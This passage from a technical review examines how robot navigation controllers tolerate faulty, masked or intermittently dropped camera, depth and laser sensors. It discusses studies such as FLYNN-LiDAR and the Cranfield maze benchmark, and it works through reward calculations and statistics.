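Jiang and colleagues tested seven recent systems in simulated buildings. Three follow instructions. Of these, NaVid and Uni-NaVid use only colour video and no map, while ETPNav uses colour and depth and builds a graph of places it can drive to. The other four search for a named object. PSL uses only colour, while VLFM, L3MVN and WMNav also use depth. Jiang and colleagues applied each fault at a fixed intensity, usually 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and left out faults in the robot's movement.

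Colour faults generally reduced success most in the colour-only systems. Low light combined with image noise reduced it by about 29% for NaVid and 31% for PSL. The black disc reduced it by 28% for PSL and about 13% for each of the two video systems. Black-out reduced it by 22% to 27% for the three colour-only systems, compared with 15% for ETPNav and nothing for L3MVN. Defocus, flare and spatter were milder, reducing success by an average of 6% to 7% across systems. Spatter was therefore far less harmful here than in ROBUSTNAV, but the two studies use different simulated droplets and intensity scales, and the newer systems contain networks trained on far more images.

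VLFM, short for Vision-Language Frontier Maps, retained the most performance under the colour faults, with an average retention score of 0.94. Uni-NaVid scored 0.64 and NaVid 0.62 on one of the two instruction datasets. VLFM builds a map from depth readings and uses BLIP-2, a network pretrained on images and text, to estimate which unexplored areas are likely to contain the object. Jiang and colleagues attribute VLFM's result both to splitting the work this way and to BLIP-2's varied training data, but they did not vary the two separately, so their results cannot show which matters more.

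Depth faults produced nearly the opposite pattern. Gaussian jitter reduced VLFM's success rate from 50% to 0% and L3MVN's from 50% to 2%, but WMNav's fell only from 55% to 49% and ETPNav's from 56% to 53%. With multipath echoes, success fell to 27% for VLFM, 34% for L3MVN, 47% for WMNav and 53% for ETPNav. Missing pixels reduced L3MVN's success to 25% and ETPNav's to 37%. Quantization barely affected the object-search systems, and L3MVN's gain of one percentage point was probably due to chance.

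Averages over such different faults can be misleading. L3MVN works normally with rounded distances and hardly at all with jittery ones, but its average retention over the four depth faults is 0.56, or about half its usual performance.

The way many systems build maps may explain why jitter does so much more harm than rounding. Suppose a map marks a patch of floor as blocked after a single reading places an obstacle there. If 200 jittery readings each have a 1% chance of landing on that patch by mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Much of the open floor is soon marked as blocked, and the planner can't find a route. Rounding to the nearest 10 centimetres can move a wall slightly but does not scatter obstacles across the room. Real mapping software usually filters its readings somewhat, so the example shows only how small errors can add up.

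### Whether damage follows reliance on the sensor

Jiang and colleagues explain their results by how much a system's decisions depend on the corrupted sensor. In their view, robustness depends on whether depth is "load-bearing", not merely on whether the system has a depth camera. WMNav, for example, gives its vision-language model a colour panorama to reason about and uses depth only to locate things in space, so depth errors have less influence on where it decides to go.

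*HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) reports that VLFM uses depth to build its map, to estimate where a detected object is, and to drive the last stretch towards it. Failure in any one of these could ruin a run.

Yokoyama and colleagues' own experiment concerns odometry, the robot's estimate of its position and heading. They compared VLFM with a learned controller that explores using only the colour images from its last 100 steps. Once an object detector finds the target, the controller that drives VLFM's last stretch takes over from the learned explorer, using depth and odometry. At each step, they added errors of up to 7 millimetres and 2 degrees to the odometry. They also made the robot's movements inexact, based on measurements of a real robot. Neither system was trained with this noise.

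On object categories absent from training, VLFM's success rate fell from 35.2% to 29.1%, while the learned explorer's fell only from 37.1% to 36.9%. Its SPL fell by up to 3 points across the tests because the robot had to correct its path more often. An error of 2 degrees shifts a wall 5 metres away by 17 centimetres on VLFM's map. The learned explorer keeps no map and receives no odometry while it searches.

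Since both systems share the last stage, the difference probably arose during the search, as the reliance explanation predicts. But this was easy to predict, because odometry noise cannot affect a network that does not receive odometry. The learned explorer may also be more vulnerable to camera noise, since it depends entirely on its camera during the search, but the experiment did not include camera noise.

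ETPNav chooses its next waypoints from depth alone, so depth should matter more to it than to WMNav. Yet Gaussian jitter lowered its success rate by 3 points and WMNav's by 6, and on average the two kept the same fraction of their success under depth faults, 0.87. Jiang and colleagues instead point to SPL, where ETPNav kept 0.79 and WMNav 0.86. That difference could come from reliance on depth, but the two systems also perform different tasks on different datasets. On the other instruction dataset, where the intensity was 0.6 instead of 0.5, ETPNav apparently kept only 0.62 under depth faults before any remedy was applied. A comparison at a single intensity is therefore weak evidence of which system depends more on depth.

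Reliance on a sensor also cannot explain why different faults in it have such different effects. VLFM depends on depth just as much in both cases, but its success rate was 49% with rounded distances and 0% with jittery ones. The size and pattern of the errors must matter as well.

*FlowDec* (2026) offers a different explanation for such differences. In its tests of instruction-following systems, changes in brightness and blur did little harm, while fog, snow and Gaussian image noise severely reduced performance. It attributes the difference to the training images, which contained plenty of variation in lighting and motion blur but no weather or heavy noise. This agrees with the finding that low light hurt NaVid most when it came with image noise. Fog and snow are unlikely in the buildings these systems drive through, so those two results matter more for the explanation than for practical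 use.

The two explanations are compatible, since training data may determine which errors a network can handle, and reliance on a sensor may determine how much the remaining errors affect the robot. But Jiang and colleagues infer reliance partly from a system's design and partly from the damage they want to explain, which makes their explanation partly circular. A fair test would measure reliance beforehand. For example, a program could stop a clean run at many points, replace the depth image with one from a different room, and count how often the next action changes. If reliance explains the damage, the systems whose actions change most often should also have the largest drops in success rate under depth noise of several intensities.

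*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) suggests that how often a system changes its actions when images in its memory are corrupted may not predict how badly its navigation suffers. The study first kept the robot on a fixed correct route, blurred some of the earlier images, and checked whether the next action changed. It then let the robots drive with corrupted memories. One system, CorrectNav, often changed its actions when its memory was blurred, but it retained the most success when only the current image was available. A changed action does little harm if the new action is also acceptable or the robot can correct it a moment later.

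The depth experiments in ROBUSTNAV support the same conclusion. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggested that their point-goal controller resisted colour faults because it relied much less on colour once it had depth. But it evidently still used colour, because low light reduced its performance by 7 points when depth was noisy, far more than chance would explain over 1,100 runs. Clean depth evidently allowed it to avoid or correct the errors that degraded colour caused. How much a controller relies on one sensor can therefore depend on the condition of the others.

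Researchers could test a modular system more directly by corrupting the input to one component at a time. VLFM, for example, could receive clean depth for its map and jittery depth for locating the object and for the final approach, then the reverse. If clean depth for the map alone brought success back to nearly 50%, the map would be the cause of the collapse, and filtering its input would be a better use of effort than retraining the controller for the final approach.

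## Masked sensors

A masked sensor delivers no real readings for an entire run. A cable may have come loose, or an experimenter may have switched the sensor off to test how well the robot navigates without it. The network has a fixed number of inputs and multiplies each one by a weight at every step, so the software has to substitute a number for each missing reading. It usually substitutes zero, and the effect depends on what a zero meant in training.

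### What a zero means

In a camera image, zero means black, so a dead camera produces the same picture as a working one in an unlit room. In a laser scan given in metres, zero means that an obstacle is touching the scanner. After the conversion that Mahzarnia and Jamshidi use, zero means that the ray met nothing within range. A dead scanner that sends zeros could therefore stop a robot that reads distances in metres, but send one that reads converted values ahead at full speed as if the floor were clear.

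Zeros are not neutral inside the network either. Suppose a unit in the first layer responds to open floor by computing

y = 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)

where the five inputs are the converted readings of the forward rays. With an obstacle 2 metres ahead, each input is 0.75 and y is −2.75. With the scanner dead, all five inputs are 0 and y is 1, the highest value the unit can have. Filling in the average reading from training would give a more moderate value, but it would still describe a scene that isn't there.

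### Cameras and laser switched off in simulation

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi switched off either or both of their robot's cameras, each time with the laser on and with it off. Their main network, FLYNN-LiDAR, is based on a fruit fly's connectome, or wiring diagram. The laser readings enter through 37 neurons that, in a real fly, carry vibration signals from bristles on the head. Three other networks received the same sensor data. Two are the image networks EfficientNet and MobileNet, each with an added memory unit. The third, SmallWorld, has about as many units as the fly network, but its links follow an artificial pattern in which most connect near neighbours and a few connect distant units.

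Each run took place in a 14 by 14 metre arena with 20 randomly placed obstacles and a random goal. All four networks ran on the same 500 arrangements under every sensor condition. A disabled camera sent zeros. The table gives the success rate in per cent, with the average number of collisions per run in brackets.

| Cameras | Laser | FLYNN-LiDAR | EfficientNet | MobileNet | SmallWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
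| Both on | On | 96.6 (2.3) | 85.2 (8.3) | 86.6 (7.7) | 88.8 (5.0) |
| Both on | Off | 83.8 (19.3) | 84.2 (8.6) | 83.8 (8.6) | 71.4 (35.6) |
| Left off | On | 73.4 (26.7) | 59.2 (58.6) | 85.4 (19.8) | 71.0 (28.5) |
| Left off | Off | 55.0 (67.6) | 55.2 (63.4) | 74.8 (36.6) | 37.4 (93.2) |
| Right off | On | 91.6 (4.9) | 66.0 (55.6) | 62.6 (66.2) | 62.4 (45.6) |
| Right off | Off | 74.4 (32.3) | 57.6 (67.3) | 55.4 (58.6) | 59.8 (74.1) |
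| Both off | On | 64.6 (40.1) | 44.6 (47.4) | 56.6 (65.3) | 53.0 (51.5) |
| Both off | Off | 45.2 (80.5) | 36.0 (67.7) | 41.2 (219.9) | 36.2 (106.3) |

FLYNN-LiDAR had the highest success rate in five of the eight rows. Of its 24 comparisons with the other networks, it won 17 by a statistically significant margin and lost two, both to MobileNet with the left camera off. The remaining five were inconclusive.

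Without cameras, adding the laser raised FLYNN-LiDAR's success from 45.2% to 64.6%, but the robot still collided 40 times per run. The paper's energy estimates imply that these runs lasted 7.7 seconds on average, so the robot hit something about five times a second. Even without the laser, the four networks reached the goal in 36% to 45% of runs using only the goal direction and the touch signal, apparently by driving towards the goal and bumping their way around obstacles. Many of these successes would count as failures if runs ended at the first collision.

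The rows with the laser off are harder to interpret because Mahzarnia and Jamshidi specify zeros for a disabled camera but give no value for a disabled laser. If their program also fills the laser scan with zeros, the robot receives 32 readings of open floor while it drives among 20 obstacles. Switching off the laser raised FLYNN-LiDAR's collisions from 2.3 to 19.3 per run even with both cameras working. False readings of open floor could explain this increase. The loss of real distances could also cause collisions, although a fly-brain network that never had a laser averaged only 2.0 per run.

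The full scan of 32 zeros would probably also be new to the network. If the arena has solid outer walls, a robot anywhere inside it is within 7 metres of at least two of them. The 90-degree gap behind the scanner can hide only one, so at least one ray would always measure less than 8 metres, and such a scan would never occur in training.

### One camera lost, on the left or on the right

FLYNN-LiDAR did worse without its left camera than without its right, while MobileNet did worse without its right. With the laser on, FLYNN-LiDAR succeeded in 73.4% of runs without the left camera and 91.6% without the right. MobileNet succeeded in 85.4% of runs without the left and 62.6% without the right. Both differences are far too large to come from the choice of arenas.

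The fly's wiring doesn't obviously explain the difference. The connectome has slightly fewer neurons for the left eye's view than for the right's, 2,208 against 2,310, but that should make losing the right camera worse. A fly-brain network without a laser was also nearly symmetrical, with 83.4% and 81.0%. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi list a learned dependence on one side, the overlap between the cameras, and the training data as possible causes, and say their runs can't separate them.

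All the networks began training on the same 500 recorded runs, so a left-right bias in those recordings alone should have pushed them in the same direction. The difference could also be due to chance, because training starts from random weights and one network may happen to rely mainly on its left camera and another on its right. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained each network only once, so their significance tests show that these particular networks differ, but a retrained MobileNet might well depend on the other camera. Averaged over the two sides, FLYNN-LiDAR scored 82.5% and MobileNet 74.0%, which is probably a fairer comparison than either side alone.

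### Cameras that fail partway or flicker

In a further test with the laser on, both cameras failed partway through the run and stayed off. FLYNN-LiDAR succeeded in 65.2% of 250 runs when the cameras were dead from the start, 72.4% when they failed after 2 seconds, 83.6% after 4 seconds and 87.6% after 6. The last figure is less impressive because a run with every sensor working lasted about 6.6 seconds, by the same energy estimates, so the robot had often nearly arrived when the cameras failed.

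FLYNN-LiDAR had the highest score at every failure time, but after correction for the number of comparisons, its lead over the next best network was significant only at 2 seconds. MobileNet did slightly worse when its cameras failed after 2 seconds (52.8%) than when it had no cameras from the start (58.0%), though the difference could be due to chance.

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi also made both cameras flicker in a four-second cycle. With the cameras off for 1 second per cycle, FLYNN-LiDAR succeeded in 93.6% of runs. With them off for 2 seconds, it succeeded in 89.6%, with 9.3 collisions per run. The best success rates among the other networks were 84.4% and 73.6%, and in the harder condition each of those networks averaged at least 24.8 collisions per run. Losing the cameras altogether lowered FLYNN-LiDAR's success rate by 32 percentage points. Losing them half the time lowered it by only 7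 points, compared with the 16 expected if the drop were proportional to the time without vision. The robot apparently corrects many of its errors when the cameras come back on.

### The claim that brain-like wiring protects a robot

FLYNN-LiDAR extends a network that Wang and Chen (2026) introduced in *FLYNN*. They report that the original network kept working after a total loss of vision without extra training, while conventional networks largely failed even after training with the camera switched off at random. They suggest that the fly network's tolerance may be related to its modularity, meaning it represents different kinds of information in separate parts of its internal state.

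A similar claim exists for liquid neural networks, a brain-inspired design in which the input affects how quickly each unit's state changes. Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, trained several networks on recordings of a human pilot flying a drone towards targets in a wood. They then tested the networks in four places, with 40 flights each towards a red camping chair. On a brick patio with other chairs in view, the two liquid networks, CfC and NCP, succeeded in 67.5% and 52.5% of flights, compared with 27.5% for an LSTM, a widely used network with memory. On an urban lawn, only CfC beat the LSTM, succeeding in 90% of flights compared with 62.5% for the LSTM and 57.5% for NCP.

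These flights tested changed scenery but not sensor loss. Chahine and colleagues also added noise to camera images, and CfC's commands changed least, but they used recorded flights, in which a wrong command cannot affect the next image. They never switched off the camera, which was the networks' only input and so all the drone had to steer by.

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's results support a weaker version of Wang and Chen's claim. Their own retrained copy of FLYNN, which has no laser, succeeded in 53.4% of runs without cameras. EfficientNet and MobileNet succeeded in 36.0% and 41.2% of runs with neither cameras nor laser. FLYNN did clearly better, but not by enough to say that it works and the other two fail.

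Scores also varied between two versions of the same network. The published FLYNN scored about 44.3% without vision and 42.1% in an arena with unfamiliar textures, while the copy scored 53.4% and 29.2%. The two had different amounts of training and faced different test runs, so chance is only one possible reason. Still, these differences of 9 and 13 points are comparable to FLYNN-LiDAR's leads of 8 to 20 points over the other networks when its cameras are off and its laser is on.

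SmallWorld is a better test of the wiring because it is also a large, sparsely connected network trained with every sensor working. It trailed FLYNN-LiDAR by 11.6 points with the cameras off and the laser on. With unfamiliar textures, FLYNN-LiDAR succeeded in 58.4% of runs and SmallWorld in 7.4%. The laser seems to have harmed SmallWorld there, since SmallWorld scored 26.8% with the laser off. But the two networks differ in more than their pattern of connections. SmallWorld has 5.4 million connections to FLYNN-LiDAR's 3.7 million, receives its laser readings at arbitrary points, and went through nearly twice as many training updates.

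Mahzarnia and Jamshidi also looked for an explanation in the networks' internal states. They measured how each camera alone shifts the state, and compared the sum of the two shifts with the shift that both cameras cause together. A cosine of 1 means that the sum and the joint shift point in the same direction. With the laser on, FLYNN-LiDAR scored 0.9955 and SmallWorld 0.9697, which seems to fit their difference in tolerance. However, the retrained FLYNN scored 0.9616, lower than SmallWorld, and still handled unfamiliar textures better, so this additivity is unlikely to be the main cause.

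### Stricter controls for the wiring

A stricter control keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing links and shuffles only which neurons they connect. When Dhiman (2026) used this degree-preserving control in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, an apparent advantage of fly wiring disappeared. The network, which had 45,669 units and was modelled on the fly's visual system, had to identify the direction in which an edge moved across its view, not navigate.

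When the fly network and a randomly wired one started from the same random weights, their errors differed by 0.002, in favour of the random network. The first comparison had shown a larger difference, with errors of 0.514 for the fly network and 0.698 for the random one after five training steps, but both had started from weights trained on the fly wiring, which put the random network at a disadvantage. In a comparison with five degree-preserving shuffles of the fly wiring, with three training runs for each, the average error was 0.5155 for the fly wiring and 0.5172 for the shuffled wiring.

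Dhiman's result shows a serious flaw in the first comparison, but it shows little about what the wiring contributes after full training, because the networks trained for only 5 or 10 steps. They had to output (cos θ, sin θ) for six evenly spaced directions θ. A network that always outputs (0, 0) has a mean squared error of 0.5 per number on this task. If Dhiman averaged the error per number, as is usual, none of the networks had learned the task yet.

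The shuffled graphs also still resembled the fly brain. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, each involving two of the graph's 1.5 million connections, so about 70% of the original connections would have stayed in place.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the wiring of a whole fly brain to move the body of a simulated fly. After full training, the real wiring still outperformed a shuffled version that kept each neuron's number of connections. When the fly walked fast and turned sharply, its average angle error was 8.3 degrees with the real wiring, 13.6 with the shuffled wiring and 13.9 with a conventional network that had more parameters. With a completely random graph, the fly lost control and its error was 125 degrees.

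The comparison was uneven because the fly network's connections had different strengths, based on counts of real synapses, while every connection in the shuffled and random graphs had a strength of 1. Jin and colleagues report that the fly wiring still did better than all the alternatives when they removed this difference. Their experiment is the best evidence here that the wiring itself can help a network learn to control movement. But all the sensors in it worked, and a fly's brain may suit a fly's body better than it suits a robot with two cameras and a laser.

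None of these studies combines a disabled sensor, repeated training runs and a thoroughly shuffled control. To test whether the wiring explains their result, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi would need to train several copies of FLYNN-LiDAR and several of a shuffled version in the same way. If the fly networks still did better as a group with the cameras off, the wiring would be the likely reason. So far, there is much better evidence that one trained fly-brain network tolerates losing its cameras than that its wiring is the cause.

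### Marking data as absent

Engineers can also deal with a missing sensor at the input by giving the network a second number for each reading, a flag that is 1 for a real measurement and 0 for a missing one. Suppose that 95% of the zeros in training come from open floor and 5% from a dead scanner, and that the planner drives at 1 metre per second in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A network that has only the zero to go on, and trains to minimise the squared error, learns the average:

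0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96 metres per second

Without a flag that marks missing data, the network drives at almost full speed with a dead scanner. With the flag, a dead scanner and a working scanner with the same readings become different inputs, so the network can learn a separate speed for each. Training must include missing data, because if the flag is always 1, the network never learns what to do when it is 0.

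In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, Rehberg and Alexis (2026) gave a drone flags of this kind. In training, the drone had one to four depth cameras at random positions and angles. The software combined their readings into one map of the directions around the drone, divided into 90 by 45 cells. Each cell contained 1/r, where r is the distance to the nearest surface, so a zero again meant free space. A second map, the validity mask, marked which cells contained a measurement.

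The full system reached its goal in 88% of simulated runs and crashed in 8%, compared with 76% and 12% for a version without the mask. That version also lacked an extra training exercise in which part of the network reconstructed both maps from the 128 numbers output by the image layers. The exercise encouraged those layers to retain information about where the cameras could see.

The exercise was essential. With the mask but without the exercise, success was 66%, lower than with neither. Crashes fell from 12% to 10%, but the share of runs that ran out of time doubled from 12% to 24%. A flag is therefore not enough unless the network learns to use it. Rehberg and Alexis did not test the exercise without the mask, so it remains unclear how much each contributes separately.

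The version without the mask may have had other clues to where the cameras were blind. The drone trained in a closed room, where most directions end at a wall or an obstacle, so a large patch of zeros would suggest a blind area. All the versions also earned a reward for flying in directions the cameras covered. In more open surroundings, free space and missing data would be harder to tell apart, and the mask might make a larger difference.

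Rehberg and Alexis also switched off one camera at random partway through a run and set its part of the mask to 0. Drones that started with two, three and four cameras succeeded in 74%, 85% and 92% of runs. Drones that had one camera fewer from the start succeeded in 78%, 87% and 91%, so losing the camera mid-run did little additional harm. On a real drone, they switched off one camera in flight and at the same moment switched on another facing the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned about 180 degrees to point the working camera at its goal, and flew on.

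This controller uses ordinary image layers and a standard memory unit, so a network can tolerate the loss of a sensor without a fly's wiring, as long as the mask is correct. Rehberg and Alexis switched off the camera themselves, so their software could mask it, but a camera that froze and kept sending its last picture would still be marked as working.

*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) uses a degree of uncertainty instead of a yes-or-no flag. Its four-legged robot builds a map of the ground from its depth cameras, and each cell stores a height and how uncertain that height is. Cells the cameras have not yet covered start as flat ground, which may be as wrong as a scan full of zeros, but the map marks them as highly uncertain.

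The usual way of combining repeated estimates would soon remove this warning, because it treats each one as new evidence. Fifty guesses about a hidden patch of ground, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, would combine into an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.07 metres, even though the cameras never saw the patch. Zhang and colleagues' program instead randomly keeps either the old estimate or the new one, favouring the more certain, so agreement between guesses does not reduce the uncertainty. Even a very certain new estimate has at most a two-in-three chance of replacing an old one, which limits the effect of a single overconfident error.

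A conventional mapping program did worse with missing data. When a box hid part of the ground from the cameras, the program filled each gap with the lowest height nearby, and the robot failed to climb onto the box. The simulated sensors had no noise, but the controller's training had not included such gaps.

When the robot used the uncertainty map, removing random points from its depth readings did not reduce its success. Success sometimes improved slightly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more cautious movement. The robot also crossed most terrains well with its upper front camera disabled, without retraining, but it struggled on two courses with high obstacles. The map could mark the hidden parts of an obstacle as uncertain, but the robot still needed their actual height to climb.

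## Dropped observations, and what a robot does during the gap

A dropped observation is a sensor reading that is temporarily missing, such as when a loose plug cuts off a camera for half a second. The robot has real readings before and after the gap, whereas a masked sensor provides none for the entire run. A controller with memory can therefore use earlier readings until the sensor returns.

A robot can wait out a gap caused by a loose plug, but other gaps end only when it moves. If sunlight through a window blinds the camera, for example, the robot has to leave the patch of light to see again.

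### One long gap and many short ones

One gap of eight seconds usually does more harm than eight gaps of one second. Suppose a robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and its last picture before the gap showed 3 metres of open floor. In a one-second gap it covers half a metre, all of which was in the picture. In an eight-second gap it covers 4 metres, and the last metre was not in the picture.

Errors in the robot's position estimate also grow faster than the gap. If the estimated heading drifts by ω radians per second, a robot moving at speed v is off to the side of its estimated position by about

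v·ω·t²/2

after t seconds. With a drift of 1 degree per second, this robot is off by 4 millimetres after one second and 28 centimetres after eight.

The network's memory can fade as well. The fly-brain network's update rule retains a fraction a of the old state at each step. With a = 0.98 and 50 steps a second, 36% of the state remains after one second and less than 2% after four, unless connections within the network renew it.

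The robot that Mahzarnia and Jamshidi tested coped far better when its cameras flickered off half the time than when they failed permanently, but those conditions also differ in the total time without vision. *Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying only the length of the gap. A simulated drone flew to a goal 50 metres away with one depth camera. Between images, it steered by a map that its software updated from the drone's own motion.

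Among regularly spaced obstacles, the drone succeeded in 97% to 100% of flights, whether a new image arrived every 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds. In another scene, where obstacles hid randomly placed passages, it succeeded in every flight with an image every 2 or 4 seconds, in 96% with one every 8 seconds, and in only 53% with one every 16 seconds. When the interval increased from 8 to 16 seconds, the share of decision steps without a new image rose only from 98.7% to 99.4%, but each gap was twice as long. How long a gap a robot can tolerate therefore depends on how well it can predict what is ahead.

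### Zeros or the last reading

During a gap, the software can send the network zeros, as it usually does for a masked sensor, or repeat the last real reading. A repeated reading resembles the training data and is almost correct at first, but it becomes less accurate as the robot moves. If the last scan showed a wall 2 metres ahead, a robot driving at 0.5 metres per second reaches the wall after four seconds while its input still shows 2 metres of free space. If the last picture showed an obstacle on the left, the robot may keep turning right because the obstacle stays in the picture.

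*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two substitutes on robot arms, which also depend on constant camera feedback. The study tested π0.5 and GR00T, two large networks that turn images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each arm had one camera viewing the scene and another on its wrist. In each test, one camera's picture either turned black or froze on its last frame until the run ended.

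Black frames could change the direction of movement immediately. With a fixed wrist-camera image, the commands stayed almost identical to normal ones (cosine similarity of at least 0.99) for the first 20 steps, about one second. Between steps 50 and 79, the similarity was close to zero, so the direction of movement was no longer related to the normal one.

Runs usually ended worse with a fixed camera frame than with black frames. When the scene camera failed at the start, π0.5 succeeded in 23.3% of runs with black frames and 2.7% with a fixed frame. The arm never exceeded a joint's speed limit with black frames, but did so in 85.3% of runs with a fixed frame. It pushed other objects out of place in 14.0% of runs with black frames and 39.3% with a fixed frame. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials with black frames and five of ten with a fixed frame.

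When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, both models dropped the object more often with black frames than with a fixed frame. The difference was small if the network also received the arm's joint positions. Without them, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of runs with black frames, and GR00T in 42.7%.

These results suggest repeating the last reading for gaps of up to about a second, then switching to another method. The study did not measure recovery because its cameras never came back, and a holding time that is safe for an arm may not suit a faster robot. Software that tracks the robot's motion can also correct the old reading. If the last reading put the wall 2 metres away and the robot has since driven 1 metre towards it, the software would change the distance to 1 metre.

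### The Cranfield maze

A 2024 benchmark by Wisniewski and colleagues at Cranfield University shows in more detail what wheeled robots do when a sensor fails in one part of a building. The simulated robot drives through a 10 by 10 metre maze with obstacles. Each run ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something, or has taken 50 steps (about ten seconds). In each run, a square zone with sides of 3, 5 or 7 metres appears at a random place. Inside it, either the camera picture turns black or random noise of up to 5 metres is added to the laser readings. The sensor works again as soon as the robot leaves the zone.

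Only the blackout zones drop observations, but both kinds of zone leave the robot without usable readings from that sensor until it gets out.

The laser controllers also received the correct distance and direction of the goal, even inside the noise. Wisniewski and colleagues trained one with PPO and the other with TD3, which learns from stored past steps and makes two estimates of future reward, using the lower one to avoid overestimating. Neither controller had memory. Each success rate is an average over five sets of 100 runs.

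After training without noise, TD3 succeeded in 87.2% of runs in a clean maze and 51.4% with 7-metre noise zones. PPO's success rate fell from 83.0% to 35.2%. Training with 3-metre noise zones raised PPO's success rate to 54.0% in the 7-metre zones but lowered it to 68.0% in the clean maze. The same training made TD3 worse at every zone size, and its success rate in the clean maze fell to 69.6%.

Wisniewski and colleagues also plotted the paths of 100 PPO runs in each of four conditions:

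| Training | Test | Successes | Crashes | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No noise | 7-metre noise zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3-metre noise zones | No noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3-metre noise zones | 7-metre noise zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

The PPO controller trained without noise crashed about as often with noise as in the clean maze. With noise it reached the goal less often, almost entirely because it timed out more, and its paths were much shorter because the robot mostly stopped making progress inside the noisy zone. The controller trained with noise never timed out, because it kept driving until it reached the goal or hit something. It crashed more often than the first controller, even in the clean maze.

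### The camera blackout zones

For the camera tests, Wisniewski and colleagues placed the goal at the centre of the maze and marked it with a pink sphere, because most of the networks couldn't learn to find a randomly placed goal by camera in the available training time. The camera controllers received no separate goal direction. After clean training, TD3 succeeded in 88.8% of runs without a blackout and 68.4% with a 3-metre zone. Success dropped severely with larger zones. If the zones always lay entirely inside the maze, a 5-metre or 7-metre square would always have covered the goal, while a 3-metre square would have covered it in only about 18% of runs.

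In a simpler test, there were no obstacles and the blackout zone surrounded the goal. The clean-trained PPO controller reached the goal in all 100 runs without a blackout and in 5 with a 3-metre zone. Many of its paths stopped inside the zone. A controller trained with 3-metre blackout zones succeeded in 75 runs, mostly by driving in circles until it happened to touch the goal.

The circles occur because a PPO controller without memory receives the same black picture at every step, so it gives the same command every time, apart from any randomness in its choice of action. A constant speed v and a constant turning rate ω move a robot in a circle of radius v/ω, and if v is zero, the robot stays where it is. Training such a controller with blackouts can only change which command it gives for a black picture.

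Too much blackout in training prevented learning altogether. PPO controllers trained with 5-metre or 7-metre blackout zones failed in the empty maze even with a working camera.

### Deriving the gamble from the reward

The reward explains why PPO learned to keep driving in the noise. The robot earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 for a collision, and lost 1/50 for every other step. A robot that stands still for all 50 steps therefore loses 1 in total, the same as for a collision.

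Suppose that a robot that keeps moving reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise crashes. Ignoring the cost of the steps along the way, its expected reward is

p·1 + (1 − p)·(−1) = 2p − 1

Stopping gives a reward of −1, while moving gives an expected reward of 2p − 1, where p is the chance of success. Moving is better whenever p is greater than zero, so even a robot with a 1% chance of success should keep driving.

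Step costs make the gamble somewhat less attractive. With R steps left, stopping costs only R/50, and a robot that moves also pays for the m steps before its run ends. Moving is then better if

p > 1/2 − (R − m)/100

At the start of a run, with R = 50 and m = 20, the robot needs a success chance above 20% for driving on to be the better choice under this reward. Halfway through, with R = 25 and m = 10, it needs more than 35%. The noise-trained controller succeeded in 49 of its 100 runs in the 7-metre zones, so driving on was still the better choice.

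A larger crash penalty changes the result. If a crash costs c, and step costs are again left out, moving is worthwhile only if

p − c(1 − p) > −1, or p > (c − 1)/(c + 1)

For c = 10, the robot needs a success chance above 9/11, or about 82%. None of the laser controllers came near that in the 7-metre zones, so a robot trained there with this penalty should learn to stop.

But the larger crash penalty would apply outside the zones too. PPO succeeded in 83.0% of runs in the clean maze, barely above the threshold, and its success rate must have been much lower early in training. It might therefore learn never to move, despite the step penalty. Wisniewski and colleagues did not test a larger crash penalty.

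The calculation explains only the behavior of the controller trained with noise. The clean-trained controller never entered a noisy zone during training, so the reward could not have trained it to stop or to drive on there.

### Memory in the Cranfield robots

Two of the camera controllers in the benchmark, PPO-LSTM and DreamerV3, had memory. PPO-LSTM adds an LSTM to PPO. DreamerV3 learns to predict how its surroundings and rewards will change, and uses those predictions to train its controller. After training without blackouts, DreamerV3 succeeded in 90.8% of runs in the normal maze and 73.2% with a 3-metre blackout zone. It therefore kept 81% of its normal success rate, compared with 77% for TD3, which has no memory. That difference is too small to credit to memory, particularly since the standard error of DreamerV3's score in the blackout was 6.8 points.

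After training with blackout zones, DreamerV3 again scored highest in the 3-metre zones, at 80.6%. Ordinary PPO scored 69.2%, and PPO-LSTM scored lowest, at 58.6%. With laser input, PPO-LSTM did not learn the task reliably at any learning rate tried. Wisniewski and colleagues found this surprising, because a robot that sees only part of its surroundings should benefit from remembering the rest.

The maze without obstacles is a clearer test of memory. A robot that enters the 3-metre zone facing the goal only has to drive straight ahead for about 1.5 to 2 metres. All four controllers trained on clean data nearly always failed, including the two with memory. With blackouts in training, DreamerV3 reached the goal in 87 of 100 runs and PPO-LSTM in 66, compared with 74 for TD3 and 71 for PPO. A memory unit is therefore not enough, because the network also has to learn to rely on it during a gap,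 and training without gaps doesn't teach this.

A black picture can also corrupt the network's memory state, because the network processes the picture as a real observation and updates the state with it. If the software flagged the picture as missing, the network could learn to keep the state unchanged.

### MEMBOT and very short gaps

*MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) presents a controller designed to keep useful information when observations are missing. The tasks involve manipulation with a robot arm, not navigation. At each step, with probability p, the program gives the controller 39 numbers describing the arm and the objects; otherwise it replaces them with zeros. A memory network summarises the history, and a second network chooses the movement. In its first training stage, the memory network also learns to reconstruct the observation from its summary, which encourages it to keep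 the relevant details.

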